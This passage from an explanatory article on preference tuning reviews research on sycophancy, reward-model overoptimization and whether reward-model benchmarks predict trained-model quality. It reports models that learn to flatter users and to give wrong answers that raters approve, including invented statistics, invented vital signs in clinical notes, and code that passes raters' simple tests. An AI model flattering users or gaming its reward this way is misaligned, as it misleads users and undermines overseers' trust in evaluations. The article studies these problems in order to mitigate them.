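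When answers can get only two possible scores, the penalty cancels the whole effect of training. Real answers vary more, so the penalty leaves room for other improvements. Suppose half of the corrections are curt and score 0.2, and the other half are friendly and score 0.8. The necessary penalty is now about 0.41. Agreement stays at 30% of all answers, but curt corrections fall from 35% to 16% and friendly ones rise from 35% to 54%, so the model still learns what people like about a good correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting one, the penalized model is the closest to what ordinary preference tuning would have produced.

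The proof assumes a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited comparisons, and PPO only approximates that optimum. The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal but didn't test whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder one.

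Using the penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief by leaving something out. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it will tend to produce answers that exploit them. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, because otherwise it would teach the model to contradict people who are right. A developer can arrange this for trivia questions, where the answer is known, but it is much harder for someone's account of a quarrel with their sister. OpenAI found it had underestimated how much people use ChatGPT for this kind of personal advice.

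Finally, a penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing does not reduce the sycophancy a model already had. In the example, the model still agrees with a falsehood 30% of the time.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, to let some users try models early and to announce even small updates.

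OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by training directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

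The traffic figures are more convincing than the offline results. OpenAI doesn't explain how far the offline test differs from the score it used in training, so some of the offline improvement may reflect training on the test's own standard. Both comparisons are also between two quite different models, so the improvements can't be attributed entirely to the sycophancy reward. Still, OpenAI used the same kind of A/B test as in April, this time to measure the outcome itself instead of relying on users' approval.

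In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations.

Sycophancy is less prominent in OpenAI's recent safety reporting. The overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the launch and doesn't mention sycophancy by name, though the card does report progress on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI now also requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely. It introduced that rule along with other safeguards against Astra's hacking abilities, so the rule isn't evidence that the tests would catch another sycophantic update.

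## What happens when training pushes hard on the score

Doctors judge diabetes treatment partly by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. In the ACCORD trial (2008), 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes received either standard treatment, aiming for an HbA1c of 7.0% to 7.9%, or intensive treatment, aiming for under 6.0%. Intensive treatment lowered the median from 8.1% to 6.4%, but after three and a half years 257 patients on it had died, compared with 203 on standard treatment. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* connects the deaths with dangerously low blood sugar, which was more common on intensive treatment. But Boyko (2010), in *ACCORD Glycemia (intensive control <6% A1C) Results Continue to Puzzle*, notes that low blood sugar could account for only about 5% to 6% of deaths in either group. An HbA1c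 of 6.4% isn't necessarily dangerous either. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with a similar trial, ADVANCE, whose patients reached the same level without extra deaths. They had started at 7.2%, so the drop in ACCORD was about twice as large. The patients differed in other ways too, but a surrogate's usefulness can evidently depend on how hard doctors push it.

### A reward model in the role of the human

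To study the same problem in preference tuning, researchers need to measure the true quality of a model's answers at many levels of optimization pressure. Human ratings on that scale are very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score is the surrogate in this experiment, and the gold score is the outcome.

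As optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then leveled off and fell.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado. Its own score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. (From 30,000 answers it picked a pothole, which the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect judge of riddles either.)

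Averaged over many prompts, the pattern is much smoother. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's average score is zero. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

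The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2 × b × d, is zero. That is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). Take a = 1 and b = 0.2, which are invented values. The peak is then at d = 2.5, with a gold score of 1.25. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so we can work out how many answers this takes:

| N | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
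| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

With best-of-N, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

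Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then the real share of any gain in the proxy score is

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

When the noise and the gold score have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

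This matters for validation across training runs. In the table, the gold score rises whenever the proxy score does for values of N up to 100, so someone who tested only those values would wrongly expect the same beyond 1,400. Harder optimization therefore belongs in a different intervention class, even if the reward model and training method stay the same.

### Later work on the curves

Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They proved a limit on how much any method can improve the gold score, assuming that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

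gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in braces sets the limit. While K is the smaller, more optimization can help. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support further gain, and more optimization risks making the answers worse.

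The first part explains why the gold score initially rises in proportion to d. Choosing the best answer is like choosing the largest of many random numbers, and the largest grows very slowly as more numbers are drawn. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the largest of a million is only about 4.9 above.

Gains from more data are similarly slow. As the researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in proportion to √(log M). With the smallest proxy, this form fit with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for growth in proportion to log M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. By the square-root rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%, so more data lets developers optimize only a little harder before the score becomes misleading.

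Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which supports the basic pattern. But their own experiments used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

Both sets of experiments also leave out human error. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, but a human rater can be wrong, and training might exploit the rater's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

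### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote short programs. The researchers trained the models with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after tuning, without telling them which was which. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

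For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on users' choices on the public website Chatbot Arena, and a specialized one, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This simple measure correlated with the human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the humans' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

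| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by raters | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, specialized | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters approved more answers because wrong ones had become more convincing. After tuning, the reading model invented more plausible statistics and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tended to write. One such program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untuned model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

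In Prentice's terms, approval no longer meant the same thing after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's code, so the raters weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how far these results apply. They examined the study's code and found that the language model had seen only the first few hundred words of each passage during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from that excerpt. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. Training therefore couldn't teach the language model to answer correctly, only to be more persuasive.

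Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both models and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

The original researchers defended their design as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long document either. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they didn't repeat the human part of the study, the specialized reward or the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. But a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the passage, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect for ordinary preference tuning. It is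 a better guide to rewards that can't reflect the facts, such as thumbs-up ratings from users who don't know the answer to their own question.

### Errors too rare to notice

A judge can be accurate on almost every answer and still be unsafe to optimize. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple example. Good answers have a true value of 0 and bad ones −1. The starting model gives a bad answer with a small probability ε. The judge, which could be a reward model or another language model, scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones a positive score γ.

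Suppose that ε is 1% and γ is 1. The judge is then off by 2 points on one answer in a hundred, so its average error is only 0.02. After ideal preference tuning at pressure β, the share of bad answers is

ε × exp(β × γ) / [ε × exp(β × γ) + 1 − ε]

| β | Bad answers | Average score from the judge | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
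| 10 | over 99% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

By β = 10 the judge is wrong about nearly everything the model writes, although its average error on the starting model's answers is still only 0.02. A developer could use the covariance theorem to predict the rise in bad answers, but only after finding and labeling some of them.

Bad answers are hard to find. A random sample of 100 answers from the starting model has a 37% chance of containing none. If there are many different kinds of bad answer, and each label corrects the judge only about one kind, the developer needs far more labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that random checking then takes roughly 1/ε times as many labels as the best possible method, or about 100 times in this example.

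The danger is somewhat smaller in practice than in the model, where all good answers get the same score, so any overrated answer beats them. With a real judge, an overrated answer has to outscore the best ordinary answers before training favors it.

### Labeling the answers that training would produce

As a remedy, Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, in which experts label answers that an optimized model would give. A developer first tunes a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge and draws answers from it, keeping rarer answers at a higher rate. Experts label these answers, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge. The real training then starts from the original model.

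The reasoning rests on a bound. Compare the model that results from the corrected judge with the ideal one that would result from the true reward. The shortfall, counting the KL penalty, is at most

(β/2) × C × V

where V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the answers that the developer samples for labeling. C measures how badly those samples can underrepresent what a tuned model would write. If a tuned model could give some answer 50% of the time and the developer samples it 1% of the time, C is at least 50.

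The developer can minimize C by finding, for each answer, the highest probability that any plausible reward could give it after tuning, then sampling answers in proportion to those probabilities. This distribution is called the envelope. A reward is plausible here if it is close to the current judge's scores, an assumption developers usually can't verify.

The researchers tried the method on clinical notes. A small language model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and an AI judge scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented ones. A stronger AI model labeled eight notes, and another used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then tuned the note-writing model with DPO.

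| | Before tuning | Tuned, judge corrected on ordinary notes | Tuned, judge corrected on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score went up in both cases, so anyone relying on it would have missed the difference. Envelope sampling prevented the harm but barely improved quality over the untuned model. The same stronger AI model labeled the eight notes and rated quality, and no doctor checked the notes, so the test shows only that the method brought the judge closer to that model.

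In the other experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It could give only the right answer or the user's. Before tuning, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so tuning at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those labels went to answers that were already right. Using 256 labels from the envelope instead lowered it to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the tuned probabilities exactly instead of training a model, which isolates the effect of choosing different answers to label but doesn't test whether the method still works when training is imperfect.

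### What a KL penalty can prevent

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the starting one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with gold and proxy models, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. At the same KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

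Staying close to the starting model limits the damage if very bad answers are rare enough, because the argument behind the limit on gains also applies to losses. If the true quality of the starting model's answers follows a bell curve, training can't lower the average by more than σ × √(2K). At a KL divergence of K = 0.08, that is 0.4 standard deviations.

The penalty is much less useful when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers get enormously inflated scores. Suppose that scores normally vary by about 1 point and are correct, but one answer in a million gets 1,000 points too many. If training raises these answers to 1% of the model's output, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only

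0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.08

The developer would see an enormous gain in reward, although the model would seem hardly changed and its answers would be no better on average. If the scores had followed a bell curve, raising the top one-in-a-million answers to 1% of the output would have added only about 0.05 points, so improving ordinary answers would have raised the reward more.

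A stronger penalty doesn't solve this, because one strong enough to keep out the inflated answers would also prevent nearly all useful learning. The inflated answers make up half of the output once exp(1,000 × β) reaches a million, at β = 0.014. At that low pressure, an ordinary answer that is one point better than another gains only 1.4% in relative odds. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, whom Dandapanthula and colleagues cite, concluded more generally in 2024 that KL penalties do not mitigate heavy-tailed errors.

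These calculations describe ideal training. In practice, PPO learns only from answers the model writes, so training may never include an answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A developer could also cap the reward, which would remove the extreme scores but not the milder overrating in the clinical notes.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Instead of trusting one score, a developer can train for the worst case among all the true rewards that are consistent with it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the developer knows the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the starting model's behavior. Many different true rewards could have that correlation. Liu and colleagues worked out which of them would be worst for a given tuned model, and showed that the true reward must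 improve by at least

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain in the proxy, and both G and the true reward are in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. It gives much more weight than KL divergence to answers that have become many times more common. Training maximizes this guaranteed improvement instead of the proxy score.

Suppose, for example, that r = 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. Ordinary tuning at pressure β then raises the proxy by β standard deviations, and χ² is exp(β²) − 1.

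| β | Gain in proxy | Gain if the correlation still held | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −1.27 |

The guarantee rises and then falls, as the gold score does. Even a correlation of 0.9 no longer rules out serious harm by β = 2. The true result would usually be better than the guarantee, because the calculation assumes the most damaging reward that fits the correlation. In five test environments, the method did better in the worst case than an earlier method that optimizes a single proxy with a similar penalty.

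The chi-squared divergence also reacts to the inflated answers that KL divergence misses. When one-in-a-million answers become 1% of the output, the chi-squared divergence is about 100. The correlation r between proxy and true reward is about 0.71 in that example, and the formula correctly gives no guarantee of improvement. But the developer has to estimate r from a sample. A sample of 10,000 ordinary answers would have a 99% chance of including none of the inflated ones. The correlation would then look perfect, and under the formula, the whole gain in the proxy would count as real.

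## Whether a better reward model yields a better trained model

Developers often choose a reward model from a public ranking by benchmark accuracy, which is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scores the best answer highest. This takes far less compute than training a language model with each candidate and testing the results, but it uses benchmark accuracy as a surrogate for the quality of the trained model. Anyone who then treats that quality as a sign of safety is relying on a second surrogate.

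Several groups have trained language models with different reward models and compared the results to check whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model. Each reward model is one data point, as each trial is in a trial-level R².

### Ten reward models with scrambled labels

An early check came from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a different group from the one that studied misleading answers. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which made 90 pairs. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement a language model gained from training on a copy:

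share of gain = (gold score after training on the copy − gold score before) / (gold score after training on the gold model − gold score before)

The shortfall is called policy regret. The correlation between a copy's accuracy and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. The 90 pairs also contain much less information than 90 independent experiments would, because they all come from the same ten reward models.

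### Votes on nine tuned chatbots

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and had real users judge models trained with different reward models. Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular reward models to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the answer the reward model scored highest, as the preferred one, with another of the 16 as the rejected one, then trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models and a few untuned ones, without knowing which was which.

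The best predictor of the votes was accuracy, measured as how often a reward model's choice between two answers matched that of earlier Arena users. Its correlation with the tuned chatbots' Arena scores was 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst, perhaps because training exploits weak areas. Accuracy at picking correct answers to math, coding and science questions predicted the votes less well, and math was the most predictive of these subjects.

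Reward models' accuracy at ranking 20 existing chatbots from best to worst had almost no correlation with the votes. On difficult prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put the chatbots in nearly the same order as users did (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it agreed with users on only 57% of individual pairs of answers, according to Frick and colleagues' published tables. Tuning with it did not improve the chatbot. A ranking averaged over thousands of answers can hide many errors about the single answers that DPO learns from.

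Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so this result doesn't mean that a high score is bad. Among good models, small differences in score may reflect little more than how closely each developer tuned to the benchmark.

The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain, because with only nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers compared dozens of combinations of measures and subjects, and the highest correlation among dozens is usually somewhat higher than it would be on new data. The gains from tuning were also small. Four of the nine tuned chatbots scored slightly below the untuned one, within the margin of error, and the best would beat the untuned one in about 55% of comparisons.

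### Seventeen PPO runs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built mostly from previously unpublished prompts. On most of it, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench. The six subjects are factuality, following precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

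The new benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven tests, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average result across the tests. All the answers came from a fairly weak model, the SFT version of Tülu 3. The researchers also tried stronger models, but too many of their 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish. The correlation might therefore be lower for a company that applies best-of-N to a strong model.

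With PPO, by contrast, strong reward models with different benchmark scores produced similar results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model separately with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. Before PPO the average was 54.1. Eight strong reward models, all built on Tülu models and trained on suitable prompts, had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, but the averages after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was −0.22. With so few points in such a narrow range, this estimate is compatible with anything from −0.80 to 0.57.

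The correlation depends heavily on which reward models one includes. The published results give these figures:

| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark scores | PPO results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight strong, matched to the language model | 8 | 55.5 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | −0.22 |
| The same and a ninth that scored 49.8 | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | −0.26 |
| These nine and three deliberately bad ones | 12 | 6.1 to 68.5 | 38.0 to 60.7 | 0.88 |
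| These nine and five mismatched ones | 14 | 49.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 60.7 | −0.72 |
| All | 17 | 6.1 to 72.6 | 38.0 to 60.7 | 0.72 |

The researchers made the three bad reward models by training them on flipped preferences. Including them produces a high correlation of 0.88, but developers don't need a benchmark to avoid a reward model that prefers the worse answer.

Three of the five mismatched reward models started from Llama 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tülu but different later training. The other two were trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. One of them had the highest benchmark score of all 17, at 72.6, and the best result in best-of-N, but PPO with it reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point.

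Malik and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They think the benchmark roughly predicts PPO results among poor reward models, but that results level off as reward models improve, and they call good accuracy necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. They advise developers to copy the recipe behind a top reward model and apply it to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model. This is sensible, though the leveling off may be partly due to the method. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which hides any later decline from overoptimization. A more accurate reward model might have allowed longer training before the decline began.

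### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy measures how often the better answer scores higher, regardless of the margin. The margin doesn't affect best-of-N either, since it only picks the highest-scoring answer. But preference tuning with a reward model shifts probability according to the size of the margin.

Suppose that a language model is equally likely to give a true or a false answer to each of many prompts. Reward model A always scores the true answer higher, but only by 0.01. Reward model B scores the true answer higher by 1 on 90% of the prompts and lower by 1 on the rest. By the exact solution for ideal tuning, the share of true answers becomes:

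| Reward model | Accuracy | True answers at β = 2 | True answers at β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 90% |

A is the more accurate reward model, but it is nearly useless for training at ordinary optimization pressure. Multiplying its scores by 100 would solve the problem here. Rescaling wouldn't help if A also gave enormously low scores to some answers, such as gibberish. Putting both reward models on a common scale would then leave A's gap between true and false answers tiny, because most of A's range would be taken up by answers that the language model never gives.

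Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general result about this. Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers that the language model is likely to write. They showed that the time PPO-like training needs to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

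If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

The researchers then tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with six reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. They made one of the six by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. Yet tuning with it raised the gold score much more slowly than tuning with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in the gold score correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the language model's own answers at −0.28. An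 average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figure for accuracy is largely due to the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. When they trained for longer, the gold score leveled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Variance seems to determine how fast training improves the language model, while accuracy affects how much it can improve.

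Reward variance also depends on the language model being tuned, because different models write different answers. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can work better than another for tuning some language models but worse for others, and they also found this in experiments with public reward models. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every language model. In drug-trial terms, the language model is part of the intervention class, so a benchmark validated on Llama may not be valid for Pythia.

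### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so researchers can check whether a correct choice was made for a good reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says they froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a cold, clinical one, but it does so because the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. A language model trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points.

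The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each comparison and check each reward model's reasons against them. They gave credit for a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons were right. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, two reward models made the right choice about equally often, 74.7% of the time for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B. But RRM-32B gave poor reasons for 59% of its right choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's test results improved only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

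Across all the models that Lai and colleagues tuned, average test results correlated at 0.37 with ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.95 with the stricter measure. The contrast was similar on two other benchmarks. However, these correlations apparently come from only seven tuned models, and the collapsed run strongly affects them. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published numbers are about 0.81 and 0.90. Checking reasons probably does help, and it would have flagged RRM-32B, but most of its apparent advantage over ordinary accuracy comes from one bad run.

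Training a reward model for accuracy alone can worsen the reasons it gives. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with poor reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding verdicts only when the reasons were also sound raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. The language model tuned with this last reward model also had the best average test results.

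Nearly all of this research has the weakness of testing few reward models. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. Their benchmark's ranking of six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO and 0.26 with those of best-of-N. They call the benchmark a "faithful predictor", and it beat two rival benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But a random ordering of six items would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy figure rests on roughly 800 to 1,000 comparisons. That makes each reward model's score more precise, but the correlation still rests on only six reward models.

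### Outcomes that leave out safety

None of these studies reports a separate safety test of the language models it trained.

| Study | What counted as a good result |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Score from a gold reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | Users' votes |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO: average of nine tests the paper doesn't name; best-of-N: seven tests of math, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat |
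| Razin and colleagues | Score from a gold reward model |
| Lai and colleagues | Average of eight tests of math, science, coding, instruction following and chat |
| Ma and colleagues | An AI judge's verdict on whether answers met the user's own criteria |

Wen and colleagues came closest to answering this question for safety. They analyzed safety prompts separately and found that a reward model's accuracy on them had a rank correlation of 0.53 with PPO results on the same prompts. But they still used the gold reward model to judge the answers. RewardBench 2 includes 450 safety prompts, and the best reward models pick the right answer on more than 95% of them. These scores show that the reward models can recognize a proper refusal, but not that a language model trained with them will refuse.

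The votes that Frick and colleagues collected are a preference score, so their 0.77 shows that one preference score predicts another fairly well. Using it to argue that an accurate reward model makes a chatbot more truthful would also require evidence that votes predict truthfulness.

### Why two good correlations may not add up

Correlations don't carry over from one link to the next. If benchmark accuracy correlates with user approval at a, and approval correlates with truthfulness at b, then the correlation between accuracy and truthfulness can be as low as

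a × b − √[(1 − a²) × (1 − b²)]

If a and b are both 0.7, the lower bound is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. The two ends can therefore be uncorrelated even when most researchers would call both a and b good correlations.

Four hypothetical reward models show how this can happen. The table lists each one's benchmark accuracy and two results for the chatbot trained with it.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | User approval | True answers |
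|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

User approval correlates at 0.71 with both the reward model's benchmark accuracy and the chatbot's share of true answers. But chatbots trained with the more accurate reward models average 65% true answers, the same as the others. Users like two unrelated things here, perhaps a pleasant style and correct facts, and the benchmark measures only the style.

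The result needn't be that bad. If benchmark accuracy adds nothing to approval as a predictor of truthfulness, the correlation between accuracy and truthfulness is a × b, or 0.49 in the 0.7 example. Accuracy would still explain less than a quarter of the variation in truthfulness (R² = 0.24). The correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if a² + b² is more than 1. If the first link is Frick and colleagues' 0.77, the second must be above 0.64. Two links of 0.92, the correlation between relapse and survival in colon cancer, would guarantee a correlation of only 0.69.

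The link from general quality to safety is probably the weaker one. In Tülu 3, the last round of reinforcement learning slightly raised the average score across all benchmarks, while the average across six safety tests fell. A developer can avoid relying on either link by taking a set of models, each trained with a different reward model, running a truthfulness or privacy test on them, and correlating the results with the reward models' benchmark accuracy. Frick and colleagues had nine chatbots suitable for such a test, which would not have required voters.

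## A rule for releasing changes on test scores alone

Before a company releases a change to its chatbot, it often runs an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asked in October 2026 when developers can skip the A/B test and release a change because it did well on a set of test questions. To answer this, he adapted the method that cancer researchers used to validate disease-free survival as a surrogate endpoint.

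### Four kinds of validity

People can mean four different things when they call a test valid:

| Kind | What it means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Verdicts on single answers match human verdicts | Agreement between the judge and people |
| Cross-system | The test ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores and human preferences for many models |
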